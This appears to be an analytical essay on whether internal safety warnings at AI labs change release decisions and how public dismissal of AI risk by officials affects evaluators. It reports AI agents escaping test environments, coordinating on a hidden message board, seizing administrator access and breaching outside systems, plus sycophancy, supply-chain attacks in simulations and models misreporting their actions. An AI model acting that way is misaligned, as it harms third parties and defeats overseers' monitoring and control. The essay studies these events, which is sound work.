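Putting evaluators in an independent team does less to reduce financial pressure. An evaluator there still owns shares in the company, so a long delay could cost her as much as it costs the engineers. She also needs the engineers' help to understand what they have built. If they see her as an inspector, they may answer her questions accurately but not volunteer anything she didn't think to ask about.

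The argument for separate evaluation teams would be much weaker if they let through as many badly tested models as integrated teams do. It would also be weaker if they regularly missed faults that the builders already knew about. Even a team that found every fault would achieve little if executives could ignore it, so a separate team also needs some power to delay a launch.

### What happened in 2026

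The Hugging Face incident is awkward for supporters of separation, because having a dedicated team did not ensure that OpenAI would catch the problem. OpenAI still had a Preparedness team in May, when its agents began exchanging messages on an improvised message board. Staff noticed the messages but did not understand their significance. OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning had not been running on the tests involved. No team could have judged evidence that nobody was collecting, so the incident is not a strong argument for integration either.

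OpenAI's handling of its next model is more encouraging for integration. On 28 September 2026, about two and a half months after the reorganisation, the company said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns raised by its researchers (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Jain said the model fell short at staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks, so OpenAI gave up a useful product by waiting.

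This is the kind of decision Chen had promised, but the timing makes it hard to credit the new structure for it. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and its executives were about to meet President Trump. Under that much scrutiny, a company might well have held back the model however it was organised. Jain also still ran a dedicated safety organisation, so the decision was made under a mixture of the two approaches.

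A simple calculation makes the disagreement clearer. A serious problem changes a release only if an evaluator finds it, reports it frankly and persuades someone to act:

P(change) = P(find) × P(report) × P(act).

Suppose integrated evaluators find 80% of serious problems and report 60% of those frankly, while separate evaluators find 50% and report 90% of those frankly. If executives act on 60% of frank reports in both cases, integration changes the release for about 29% of problems and separation for 27%. If close friendships with the builders reduced the integrated team's frank reporting from 60% to 50%, its result would fall to 24%, below the separate team's. The numbers are invented, but they show how a small change in frankness could reverse which arrangement is better. Raising the share of reports that executives act on from 60% to 90% would help more than changing where evaluators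 sit, since it would bring the integrated team to 43% and the separate one to about 41%.

A company could also have evaluators sit with the developers and read the training plans, while a manager outside the research division sets their pay and decides on their promotions. NASA gave some of its engineers a similarly separate chain of authority after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. If this arrangement let evaluators find 80% of problems and report 80% of those frankly, and executives acted at the original rate, about 38% of problems would lead to a change in the release.

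OpenAI could find out which approach works, because it already divides its testing by subject. It could leave the biology evaluators inside research for a year and have the cybersecurity evaluators report to someone outside research, then swap the arrangements. The swap would be necessary because the two subjects differ in difficulty. For each serious finding, OpenAI would record when someone first noticed the problem, whether the warning reached the Safety Advisory Group intact, and what changed as a result. With only a handful of launches a year, it would not get an answer quickly.

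## Do internal warnings change decisions?

Without records like that, outsiders have to judge from individual cases, which become public through leaks, company announcements and reports written after something went wrong. Even a well-documented case may not show that a warning had influence, because the company may have had other reasons for doing what the employee wanted.

### Before the Hugging Face breach

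Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security protocols. Months later, in July 2026, agents running on models under test escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations.

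The New York Times revealed the exchange that September in a story that also ran as Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) and, at greater length, on DT Next. Its reporters saw the messages, which is good evidence that the employees gave a warning. The evidence that nothing changed afterwards is weaker because it comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. The story does not give their jobs, so they may not have been evaluators. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the story discloses.

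Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He added that it had slowed some development, but recognised "a need to move faster". In the story, he does not dispute the emails.

Some outside researchers who gave their names had a similar experience. The security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security, said his team's report of a flaw in ChatGPT stalled until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

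The best support for the two employees comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which estimates that the company's current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That system reflects what OpenAI learned from the breach, so one installed in the spring might have missed more. OpenAI estimates that the system also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The executives had cited the schedule, but agreeing to the request could have taken computing power as well as time.

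OpenAI's staff also missed signals from the agents themselves. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the internal team that noticed the message board in late May also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. It is unclear whom the team told. The on-call staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June had traced a security alert to the same message board. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the leaders of the response still did not know about the message board, or did not grasp what it meant. According to OpenAI's technical report, hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

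OpenAI published two descriptions of these missed signals on the same day in August. In the technical report, it wrote that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter summary it used "should". OpenAI therefore acknowledged only in the summary that its staff ought to have acted on what they had already seen.

The emails reached people who had the power to act but declined to, whereas the May observation apparently never reached the people who needed it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Such rules could have helped in May, but they would have done less for two employees who had already taken their concern to the top of the company.

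### An update that felt off

The warning about an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, was much vaguer. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone, thought the candidate version was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team raised this in its "vibe check", an informal trial before release, and started a Slack channel to discuss it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update.

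The company also had results from a small trial, in which users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was flattering them excessively. It told one user that the idea of opening a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

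According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some hands-on testers of a model update felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. The company had to decide whether these subjective impressions were reason enough to withhold an update that had good results. It launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

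That is hard to reconcile with the Slack channel, which three employees described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but gave only a general impression in the formal review. In that case, the most useful part of the warning would not have reached the decision-makers. OpenAI also has a reason to prefer the vaguer version, because it makes ignoring the warning look more forgivable.

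A test for sycophancy would have helped the testers. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, but OpenAI had none in its release process. The people with doubts therefore had only their impressions to weigh against data on what users liked. That data was part of the problem, because users enjoy flattery and OpenAI later found that it had given too much weight in training to the answers they rated highly.

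After the reversal, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good. This gave later testers more power than the Model Behavior team had in April. But OpenAI changed its rules only after public embarrassment, so the change can't be credited to the testers' warning alone.

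Acting on the warning would also have had limited benefit, because people would have kept using the March version, which OpenAI restored anyway and which Altman also considered too sycophantic. Competition soon made user numbers urgent again. In October 2025, Turley told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

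An older case shows how a warning's effect can fade. In 2020, OpenAI employees debated whether to let Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions, use the company's language model. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others argued in memos and on Slack that the arrangement was risky, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. It is unclear how much Krueger's tests influenced either step. By late 2025, OpenAI was preparing to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

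### When findings changed a release

In May 2025, Anthropic's tests showed that Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key measures of dangerous ability. The executives who received these results launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against catastrophic misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They did so because Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed these safeguards, although it had not established the need.

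The finding probably affected when Anthropic introduced the safeguards more than whether it would. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that Anthropic had thought it might need them for Sonnet 3.7. While preparing to release Opus 4, the company decided to launch it with the safeguards, which gave staff time to build and test them. If Opus 4 had scored no better than its predecessor, Anthropic could have postponed the safeguards or used them anyway. Only people who saw the discussions could say which was more likely.

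OpenAI's evaluators had a larger effect in August 2026, when their preliminary results suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Company leaders received these results while they were still dealing with the breach. OpenAI slowed Astra's release and voluntarily told the White House about its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also restricted the model's most advanced cybersecurity features at launch. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the company's caution to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

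It is harder to say how much the same finding contributed to OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI attributed its slowdown to both the breach and the evidence about Astra. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra more than a week later. The evaluators' influence is easier to see in OpenAI's requirement, introduced on 7 August, for monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

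OpenAI also made monitoring mandatory for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This is close to what the two employees had wanted in the spring. Their emails may have contributed to the decision, but the breach is a much more obvious reason for it, because it had shown executives what could happen in an unmonitored test.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September is more encouraging, because OpenAI acted before customers had the model. OpenAI had expected to launch it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. It announced the decision a day before its annual developers' conference, when disappointing customers was especially awkward. The safety tests had also raised concerns about the kinds of behaviour that OpenAI promised,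 after the GPT-4o update, to treat as reasons to block a launch.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier makes this decision harder to interpret. In one set of simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked the software supply chain (software that other programs depend on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested the models without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may again have suspected that it was in a simulation. OpenAI released Astra but withheld the next model, GPT-6.1, over a similar kind of problem. Perhaps GPT-6.1 behaved worse, or the incidents disclosed in September had made OpenAI's leadership more cautious. Scores for both models on the same tests would help to distinguish these explanations.

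### Which warnings get a response?

The successful findings about Opus 4 and Astra had an advantage over the emails and the testers' unease because the companies had already written down what would happen if a model might be too dangerous, and they treated uncertainty as a reason for caution. The evaluators did not have to prove that either model would cause a disaster. The Model Behavior team thought something felt wrong and was asking OpenAI to give up an update that users liked, and the two employees were asking executives to accept delays that no rule required.

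The recommended responses also differed. Anthropic could add safeguards to Opus 4 and still launch it, and OpenAI could restrict part of Astra while selling the rest. A company can accept a warning more easily when acting on it leaves the product mostly intact. This may encourage evaluators to recommend a restriction when they would prefer a delay, much as the evaluator in the earlier example settled for a caveat.

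Thresholds may be only part of the reason companies act on findings, because companies tend to write them for dangers they already take seriously. An executive who worries about biological weapons may approve both a strict rule and a strict response, and might have acted on the finding without the rule. Formal systems can also fail. The alert on 27 June came from an official monitoring tool, but the people responsible for responding still let the test run.

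Companies can also withdraw their rules. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its control over them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026. In August, as OpenAI paused some of its work, Anthropic argued that following the safeguards in its 186-page report would make a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, Axios reported. That may have been the right technical judgement, but after the rollback, an Anthropic evaluator who wanted a pause could no longer point to a written promise.

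### The staff letter

Some employees have taken their concerns to governments and the public. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 employees of the leading American labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and the number of signatories later passed 1,300. The signatories came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta and included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

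Employees at frontier US AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down in case the world needed it later, but did not ask any company to stop training a model that summer.

OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company. It said AI development might "at some point in the future" become fast enough to need pacing, according to the text Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter influenced OpenAI's public statements, since the company was responding to it, but a company can endorse a request to the government without changing its own plans.

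Nolan later wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training partly in response to the growing concern that had produced the letter. OpenAI's explanation of its pause cites the breach and the evidence about Astra but does not mention the letter. The dates also suggest that the breach was the main cause. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The letter's publication and the report that Altman had blamed the breach for the pause in training were only two days apart.

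The letter may still have influenced the decision. Executives could have known what their staff thought weeks before publication, and some executives signed it. A leader who fears losing researchers to a rival may find it easier to slow down after hundreds of researchers have asked for ways to slow down. OpenAI would also have a reason not to mention staff pressure, because it would rather appear to have acted on technical evidence. Minutes or messages from the days before the pause could show whether the letter came up.

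### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on 7 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. In a social-media post, he accused AI companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He had worked on training models for three years, first at OpenAI, where he thought staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. At Anthropic, he wrote, people understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because they expected rivals to be less responsible. His warning concerned whole companies rather than a particular test or release.

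Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly supported parts of his account while remaining at Anthropic, which was unusual and made it harder to present him as a lone dissenter. By the end of the month, Anthropic executives had called on AI developers to slow down and Altman had endorsed the proposal, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The timing alone does not show that his resignation persuaded either company's leaders.

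But Altman had already said on a podcast after the breach that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare, and his company had endorsed the staff letter in July. Coxon therefore cannot have given him the idea, although Coxon may have affected when Altman repeated it or how strongly he put it.

On 4 September, three days before Coxon's post, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also urged the leading labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work (New York State Assembly, 2026). The breach may also have caused both the resignation and the executives' statements. When Marks explained his concern, he pointed to models that had hacked their way out of tests. If a common cause made everyone more cautious, the executives could have spoken soon after Coxon even if they had never read his post.

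The size of Coxon's contribution depends on how likely the call was without him. Suppose there was a 60% chance that the executives would call for a slowdown that month if he stayed silent, and a 75% chance if he resigned publicly. Assuming that his resignation could not have made the call less likely, the probability that it made the difference, given that he resigned and they did call, is

(0.75 − 0.60) / 0.75 = 20%.

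If the chance without him was only 15%, the same formula gives 80%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the breach, Altman's earlier remarks and the lawmakers' appeal suggest that the chance without him was fairly high. Coxon probably deserves more credit for making insiders' fears public than for changing the executives' minds.

The executives' call is also weak evidence that a decision changed. A leader can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still train stronger models because rivals have not agreed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in the last week of September, after discovering that its latest model had broken through new safeguards to reach the internet and that earlier cases of unauthorised access had gone unnoticed. Those discoveries explain the pause better than a resignation three weeks earlier.

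### The warnings nobody hears about

The known cases are a poor guide to how often companies listen to internal warnings. An ignored warning becomes news when something goes wrong and reporters ask who knew. When a company acts on a warning, often the only visible result is a slightly later launch or a safeguard that customers never notice. If executives had agreed to monitor the tests and the monitors had stopped the agents in time, the two employees' emails might never have been reported.

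Suppose a company receives 100 serious warnings in a year and acts on 70 of them. Three of the 30 it ignores lead to visible harm. The table's figures for the chances of publicity are invented.

| What happened to the warning | Number | Chance that it becomes public | Expected public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company acted on it | 70 | 2% | 1.4 |
| The company ignored it and harm followed | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
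| The company ignored it and no visible harm followed | 27 | 2% | 0.5 |

The company ignored 30% of the warnings, but those warnings make up about 68% of the public cases. A reader of the news would think the company is much less responsive than it is.

Companies can bias the record in the other direction by publicising their good decisions. If this company announced 20% of the warnings it acted on, the public would know of 14 such cases, and ignored warnings would make up only about 17% of the known total. The accounts of Opus 4, Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra come largely from the companies' own announcements, which the companies would not have made if they had overruled the evaluators. Labs that publish little and whose employees don't talk to reporters would barely appear in the record, so the concentration of cases at OpenAI and Anthropic does not mean that other labs ignore fewer warnings.

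Knowing the outcome also makes an ignored warning look more convincing than it did at the time. A test of hacking ability is bound to trigger security alerts, and the staff on call on 27 June may have seen many harmless ones before. If an executive rejects ten warnings and nine of them are mistaken, she will probably become known for the one that was right. To judge her fairly, we would need to see the other nine, as well as the launches she delayed over dangers that may never have been real.

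## What happens when leaders or officials publicly dismiss the concerns?

Public dismissal means a leader or official openly treating safety concerns as false, trivial or insincere. President Trump did this in September 2026, when he publicly rejected warnings about AI. OpenAI executives had turned down two worried employees that spring, but they did so in private. Unlike a private refusal, a public dismissal reaches evaluators at every lab, including those who have not yet found anything worrying.

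### The record of autumn 2026

In the week that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became news, reporters asked Trump about the danger from AI. He told one "It's going to be fine" and said people would always have something to stop the machines, according to the L.A. Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*. He said he had no concerns about the pace of AI, only about failing to win. Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm* reports that in Ireland on 13 September, he complained of "negative forces" raising things that he said would never happen.

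The next day Trump posted about AI at least five times, according to the Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*, which relays a CNBC report. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In one post, he claimed that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He ended it by telling "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware, according to TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*. Trump did not say whom he meant by leakers, but a lab employee who had shown internal messages to a reporter could reasonably have thought he meant her.

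Even that day, Trump was not entirely consistent. He told the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, by phone that the whole thing was a hoax but that "we have to be a little bit careful", CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reports. Over the following weeks, his tone changed more than his position. In October he was still calling AI holdouts "THE ENEMY", according to Kyrylenko's *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics* (2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that his government opposed any robust regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

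David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, focused on the motives of those raising concerns. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop". When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development, Sacks answered that companies should slow down by themselves if they wanted to. Ракурс's *Розробники ШІ просять уряд про жорсткіше регулювання* reports that in the same post he told them to stop pretending METR was independent, because he considered it closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff. That remark targeted evaluators more directly than anything Trump posted, since METR's whole business is assessing models.

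Vice-President J. D. Vance was more measured. He called the companies' requests for regulation a possible "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*) and told anyone building Frankenstein to stop. But according to The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation*, he also said everyone he knew considered Amodei earnest, not cynical.

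Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, warned Washington in July against "science fiction" fears, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he later called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" but also said that labs running unsafe experiments should shut down.

### Their reasons

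Trump cited competition with China more often than any other reason. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also said that emergency regulation would lose the race, and Sacks thought China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. This is a serious argument against one country slowing down alone. Sam Altman answered that no amount of competitive pressure could justify recklessness. The China argument concerns what to do about a danger, so an evaluator could accept all of it and still report that a model had escaped from its test environment.

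Doubt about the companies' motives is harder to assess, partly because those who dismissed the concerns described effects of regulation that are hard to reconcile. According to Arvinte (2026), in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea*, Vance worried that new rules could shield the leading labs from antitrust law and let them act like a cartel. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that would drive them into bankruptcy.

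Vance's version is more plausible, because a large company can often afford compliance more easily than a small one. Fight for the Future, a campaign group that thinks AI is dangerous, also distrusts the companies' proposals. But the companies' warnings had visible financial costs. AI-related shares fell sharply around the world on 14 September, and Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because of safety concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*.

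People who dismiss the concerns have financial interests too. Huang sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that Trump spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies with AI projects. These interests don't settle who is right. There is also much less reason to suspect commercial motives when an evaluator asks for a delay that could cost her money.

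Vance's third reason was that he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life. He was rejecting a forecast, not a test result. He took one finding about current models very seriously, complaining that Anthropic had built a powerful hacking tool that companies desperate to defend themselves could not access.

The government had taken such findings seriously before. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials enough in the spring that Trump ordered a framework for overseeing the release of advanced models, according to the L.A. Times. An industry source told the paper that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried in the administration. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* had concluded that officials now saw safety concerns as more than hand-wringing. The president's posts alone would therefore have led an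 evaluator to underestimate her influence in Washington.

### What the lab chiefs said

Most of the executives who could act on evaluators' findings publicly agreed with the warnings. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, although he described Anthropic as more responsible than its rivals. Altman endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the call, The Tribune reports. Altman also criticised companies that would slow down only if others did, according to Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*.

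Documented cases of lab leaders belittling their own safety staff are hard to find. Yann LeCun came fairly close in October 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist and told The Wall Street Journal that fears of AI becoming powerful enough to endanger humanity were "complete B.S." He was attacking an idea and not his colleagues, but a Meta employee testing models for loss of control would have known what a very senior scientist thought of her subject. OpenAI's security chief belittled the Hacktron researchers, but they did not work for him. For the Chinese labs, there seems to be no public case either way.

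The shortage of public cases may mean that leaders respect their safety staff, or that they express contempt for them only in meetings. This would do more damage, because the evaluator would have to keep working with everyone who heard it.

### Less hope of being heard

Dismissal could make an evaluator think that speaking up is pointless. Sherf and colleagues found that believing that speaking up has an effect is the better predictor of how much people do it, so this effect of dismissal could be important. But it should depend on who dismisses the concerns, since Trump does not decide whether Anthropic launches a particular model. In September, an Anthropic evaluator heard the president call her fears a hoax and her chief executive call the pace of development reckless, and the chief executive's view was more relevant to her next report.

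Trump's later policy may even have made internal objections more valuable. Tom's Hardware reports that after talks with the White House, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised to "self-police" their AI development. If the government leaves most decisions to the companies, fewer outside checks can take the place of a warning from inside. An evaluator who had counted on new laws would still have reason to feel discouraged.

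The nearest comparison is research on civil servants. American politicians often campaign against "the bureaucracy", and *Assessing the Impact of Bureaucracy Bashing by Electoral Campaigns* (Garrett et al., 2006) examined the consequences, drawing on the views of senior career officials and political consultants. Officials thought the attacks hurt morale and made it harder to recruit good people. These are the opinions of people who disliked the attacks, and the researchers did not measure how the officials' work changed.

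*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) measured the job performance of US federal procurement officers. The researchers matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to compare the same officer under presidents of her own party and of the other. Contracts overseen by officers whose party was out of power had cost overruns about 8% higher than average, which the researchers attribute to lower morale.

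The study cannot isolate the effect of dismissal, because serving under a president of the other party is different from being insulted by a president. It does suggest that discouraged experts can stay in their jobs, make no complaint and do slightly worse work. At a lab, an evaluator might run every required test but stop reading extra transcripts. Counting resignations or objections would not detect that change.

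### More fear

A warning to "leakers" from someone who claims criminal power over an industry could frighten people directly. The best-known evidence on scientists and political pressure comes from Canada, where Stephen Harper's government required many federal scientists to get approval before giving interviews. In 2013 their union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, invited 15,398 members to take a survey, and 4,069 responded. The results were published as *The Big Chill*.

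Ninety per cent of respondents felt they could not speak freely to the media about their work. 86% thought they would face censure or retaliation if they shared concerns with the public or the media about a departmental decision that could harm public health, safety or the environment. About a quarter said someone had directly asked them to leave out or change information for non-scientific reasons.

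Only 26% of the members responded, and the most aggrieved were probably the most likely to do so. If none of the non-respondents felt restricted, the true share would be about 24% (0.90 × 4,069 ÷ 15,398), which is a lower limit. A more basic problem is that the survey cannot separate the effect of what unfriendly ministers said from the effect of formal rules that required scientists to get permission to speak.

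The fear also lasted after the rules changed. Justin Trudeau's government told scientists in late 2015 that they could speak to the media, but when the union repeated the survey in 2017, 53% still felt unable to speak freely. Similarly, Trump's milder remarks in November 2026 may not have undone any effect of his September posts.

Some American federal scientists have reported censoring themselves without being told to. In 2018, during Trump's first term, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, surveyed more than 63,000 scientists at 16 federal agencies, and about 4,200 replied. Nearly a fifth said they had been asked to omit the phrase "climate change" from their work. About as many said they had avoided the phrase or the subject without instructions. The response rate was only about 7%, so these shares are weak evidence about federal scientists in general.

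In 2003, members of Congress publicly questioned whether the National Institutes of Health should fund certain research, much of it on sexual health. Joanna Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists involved and used the interviews to design a survey that 82 completed. In *The Chilling Effect* (2008), she reports that about half of the survey respondents now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter had dropped entire topics. She had no comparison group, so some might have changed topics anyway.

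If evaluators reacted similarly, they would probably keep reporting their results, but in blander language. A sentence about a model "escaping" might become one about "unexpected network access". Fear of the government should also affect contact with reporters more than conversations with a manager. But an evaluator who gets used to writing cautiously for outsiders could start using the same wording in the internal report that informs a release decision.

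Unlike lab evaluators, the Canadian and American scientists depended on the government for their salaries or grants, which is an important limit on the comparison. Trump can create problems for Anthropic, but Amodei decides whether its evaluators keep their jobs.

### Lower standing inside the company

When officials publicly dismiss safety concerns, colleagues may take an evaluator less seriously, even if she is neither discouraged nor afraid. Sacks has portrayed alarm about AI as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". In October 2025 he said that the real issue with Anthropic was its political agenda, not its research, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. An engineer who believes this may start to treat a colleague's test result as part of a campaign.

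*The Effect of Ad Hominem Attacks on the Evaluation of Claims Promoted by Scientists* (Barnes et al., 2018) tested how attacks on scientists affect people's opinion of their claims. In one experiment with 439 college students and another with 199 adults, participants read scientific claims, each accompanied by criticism of the evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both. Attacks on the scientist could lower people's opinion of a claim as much as criticism of the evidence did. Alleging a conflict of interest was about as damaging as alleging fraud.

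That is discouraging because conflicts of interest are easy to allege at a lab, where almost everyone owns shares in the company, used to work for a rival or has friends at an organisation like METR. But the participants in these experiments didn't know the scientist or the subject. A lab engineer can read the transcripts to see what the model did, and may have worked with the evaluator for two years. Attacks on motives are therefore likely to do the most harm when the evidence is ambiguous, such as when evaluators had to use their judgement to set a threshold.

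An outside attack could also improve an evaluator's standing. Engineers who dislike the politician calling their colleague a traitor may defend her more warmly than before. Several lab chiefs had publicly sided with the evaluators by then, which made it harder for a junior manager to dismiss their concerns.

The employer's relations with the government could affect evaluators' influence more than any change in personal respect for them. ABC News reports that the Pentagon has tried to label Anthropic a security risk and that the government temporarily banned one of its advanced models. Executives who expect an alarming system card to provoke another ban or another presidential post have a reason to prefer milder wording. They might ask an evaluator to tone down a sentence even if they like and believe her.

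### Leaving or speaking out

Safety evaluators may leave when leaders publicly dismiss their concerns. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, studied the careers of millions of federal employees between 1988 and 2011. Presidential elections increased departures among senior career employees, especially at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose views differed from the new president's. The researchers argue that these employees care about policy and leave partly because they lose influence over it.

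Spenkuch and colleagues found no such political cycle in the civil service as a whole. Both results can be true if the effect is concentrated among senior officials, who had influence to lose. In a lab, that would make the head of an evaluation team more likely to leave than a recent hire. But a new president also changes budgets, priorities and bosses. Trump's posts did not change who ran OpenAI or Anthropic, so any effect on departures from the labs should be smaller.

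The departures of autumn 2026 offer little evidence on whether public dismissal drives people to leave. Coxon had already resigned and Benton had already left Anthropic before Trump began posting about a hoax. Robinson left OpenAI afterwards, but his complaint was about the company's safety culture. In Kempner's study, only four researchers moved to more secure jobs because of the controversy, far fewer than changed their wording.

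Dismissal can also make people speak out more. About a tenth of Kempner's respondents said the controversy had strengthened their commitment to finishing their research and making it widely known. In Canada, scientists held a mock funeral for evidence outside Parliament in July 2012 to protest the government's treatment of their work. They were angry about research cuts as well as restrictions on speaking, so dismissal was only one of several provocations.

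Public dismissal may have prompted one former lab worker to speak out. Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on AI safety at Google, wrote publicly on 14 September that he sincerely believed AI could kill everyone, Ракурс reports. Trump called this idea a hoax the same day. But Coxon had resigned a week earlier and Amodei had published his essay two days before, and either event could explain Chughtai's post at least as well. Lab employees were also already speaking publicly before Trump's remark, as more than 1,300 of them had signed their letter in July.

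Dismissal may look more provocative than it is. Five times as many of Kempner's respondents removed controversial words as became more determined. The determined ones give interviews, while nobody sees the sentences that cautious scientists delete. An official could therefore get fewer warnings from most experts and still face louder opposition from a few.

### How to measure the effect on evaluators

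Nobody has published a study of how public dismissal affects evaluators at AI labs. All the evidence above comes from civil servants, grant-funded scientists and people reading about strangers. A useful study would need to separate the effect of a president's words from the effect of an employer's, and to check whether evaluators soften their warnings as well as whether they withhold them.

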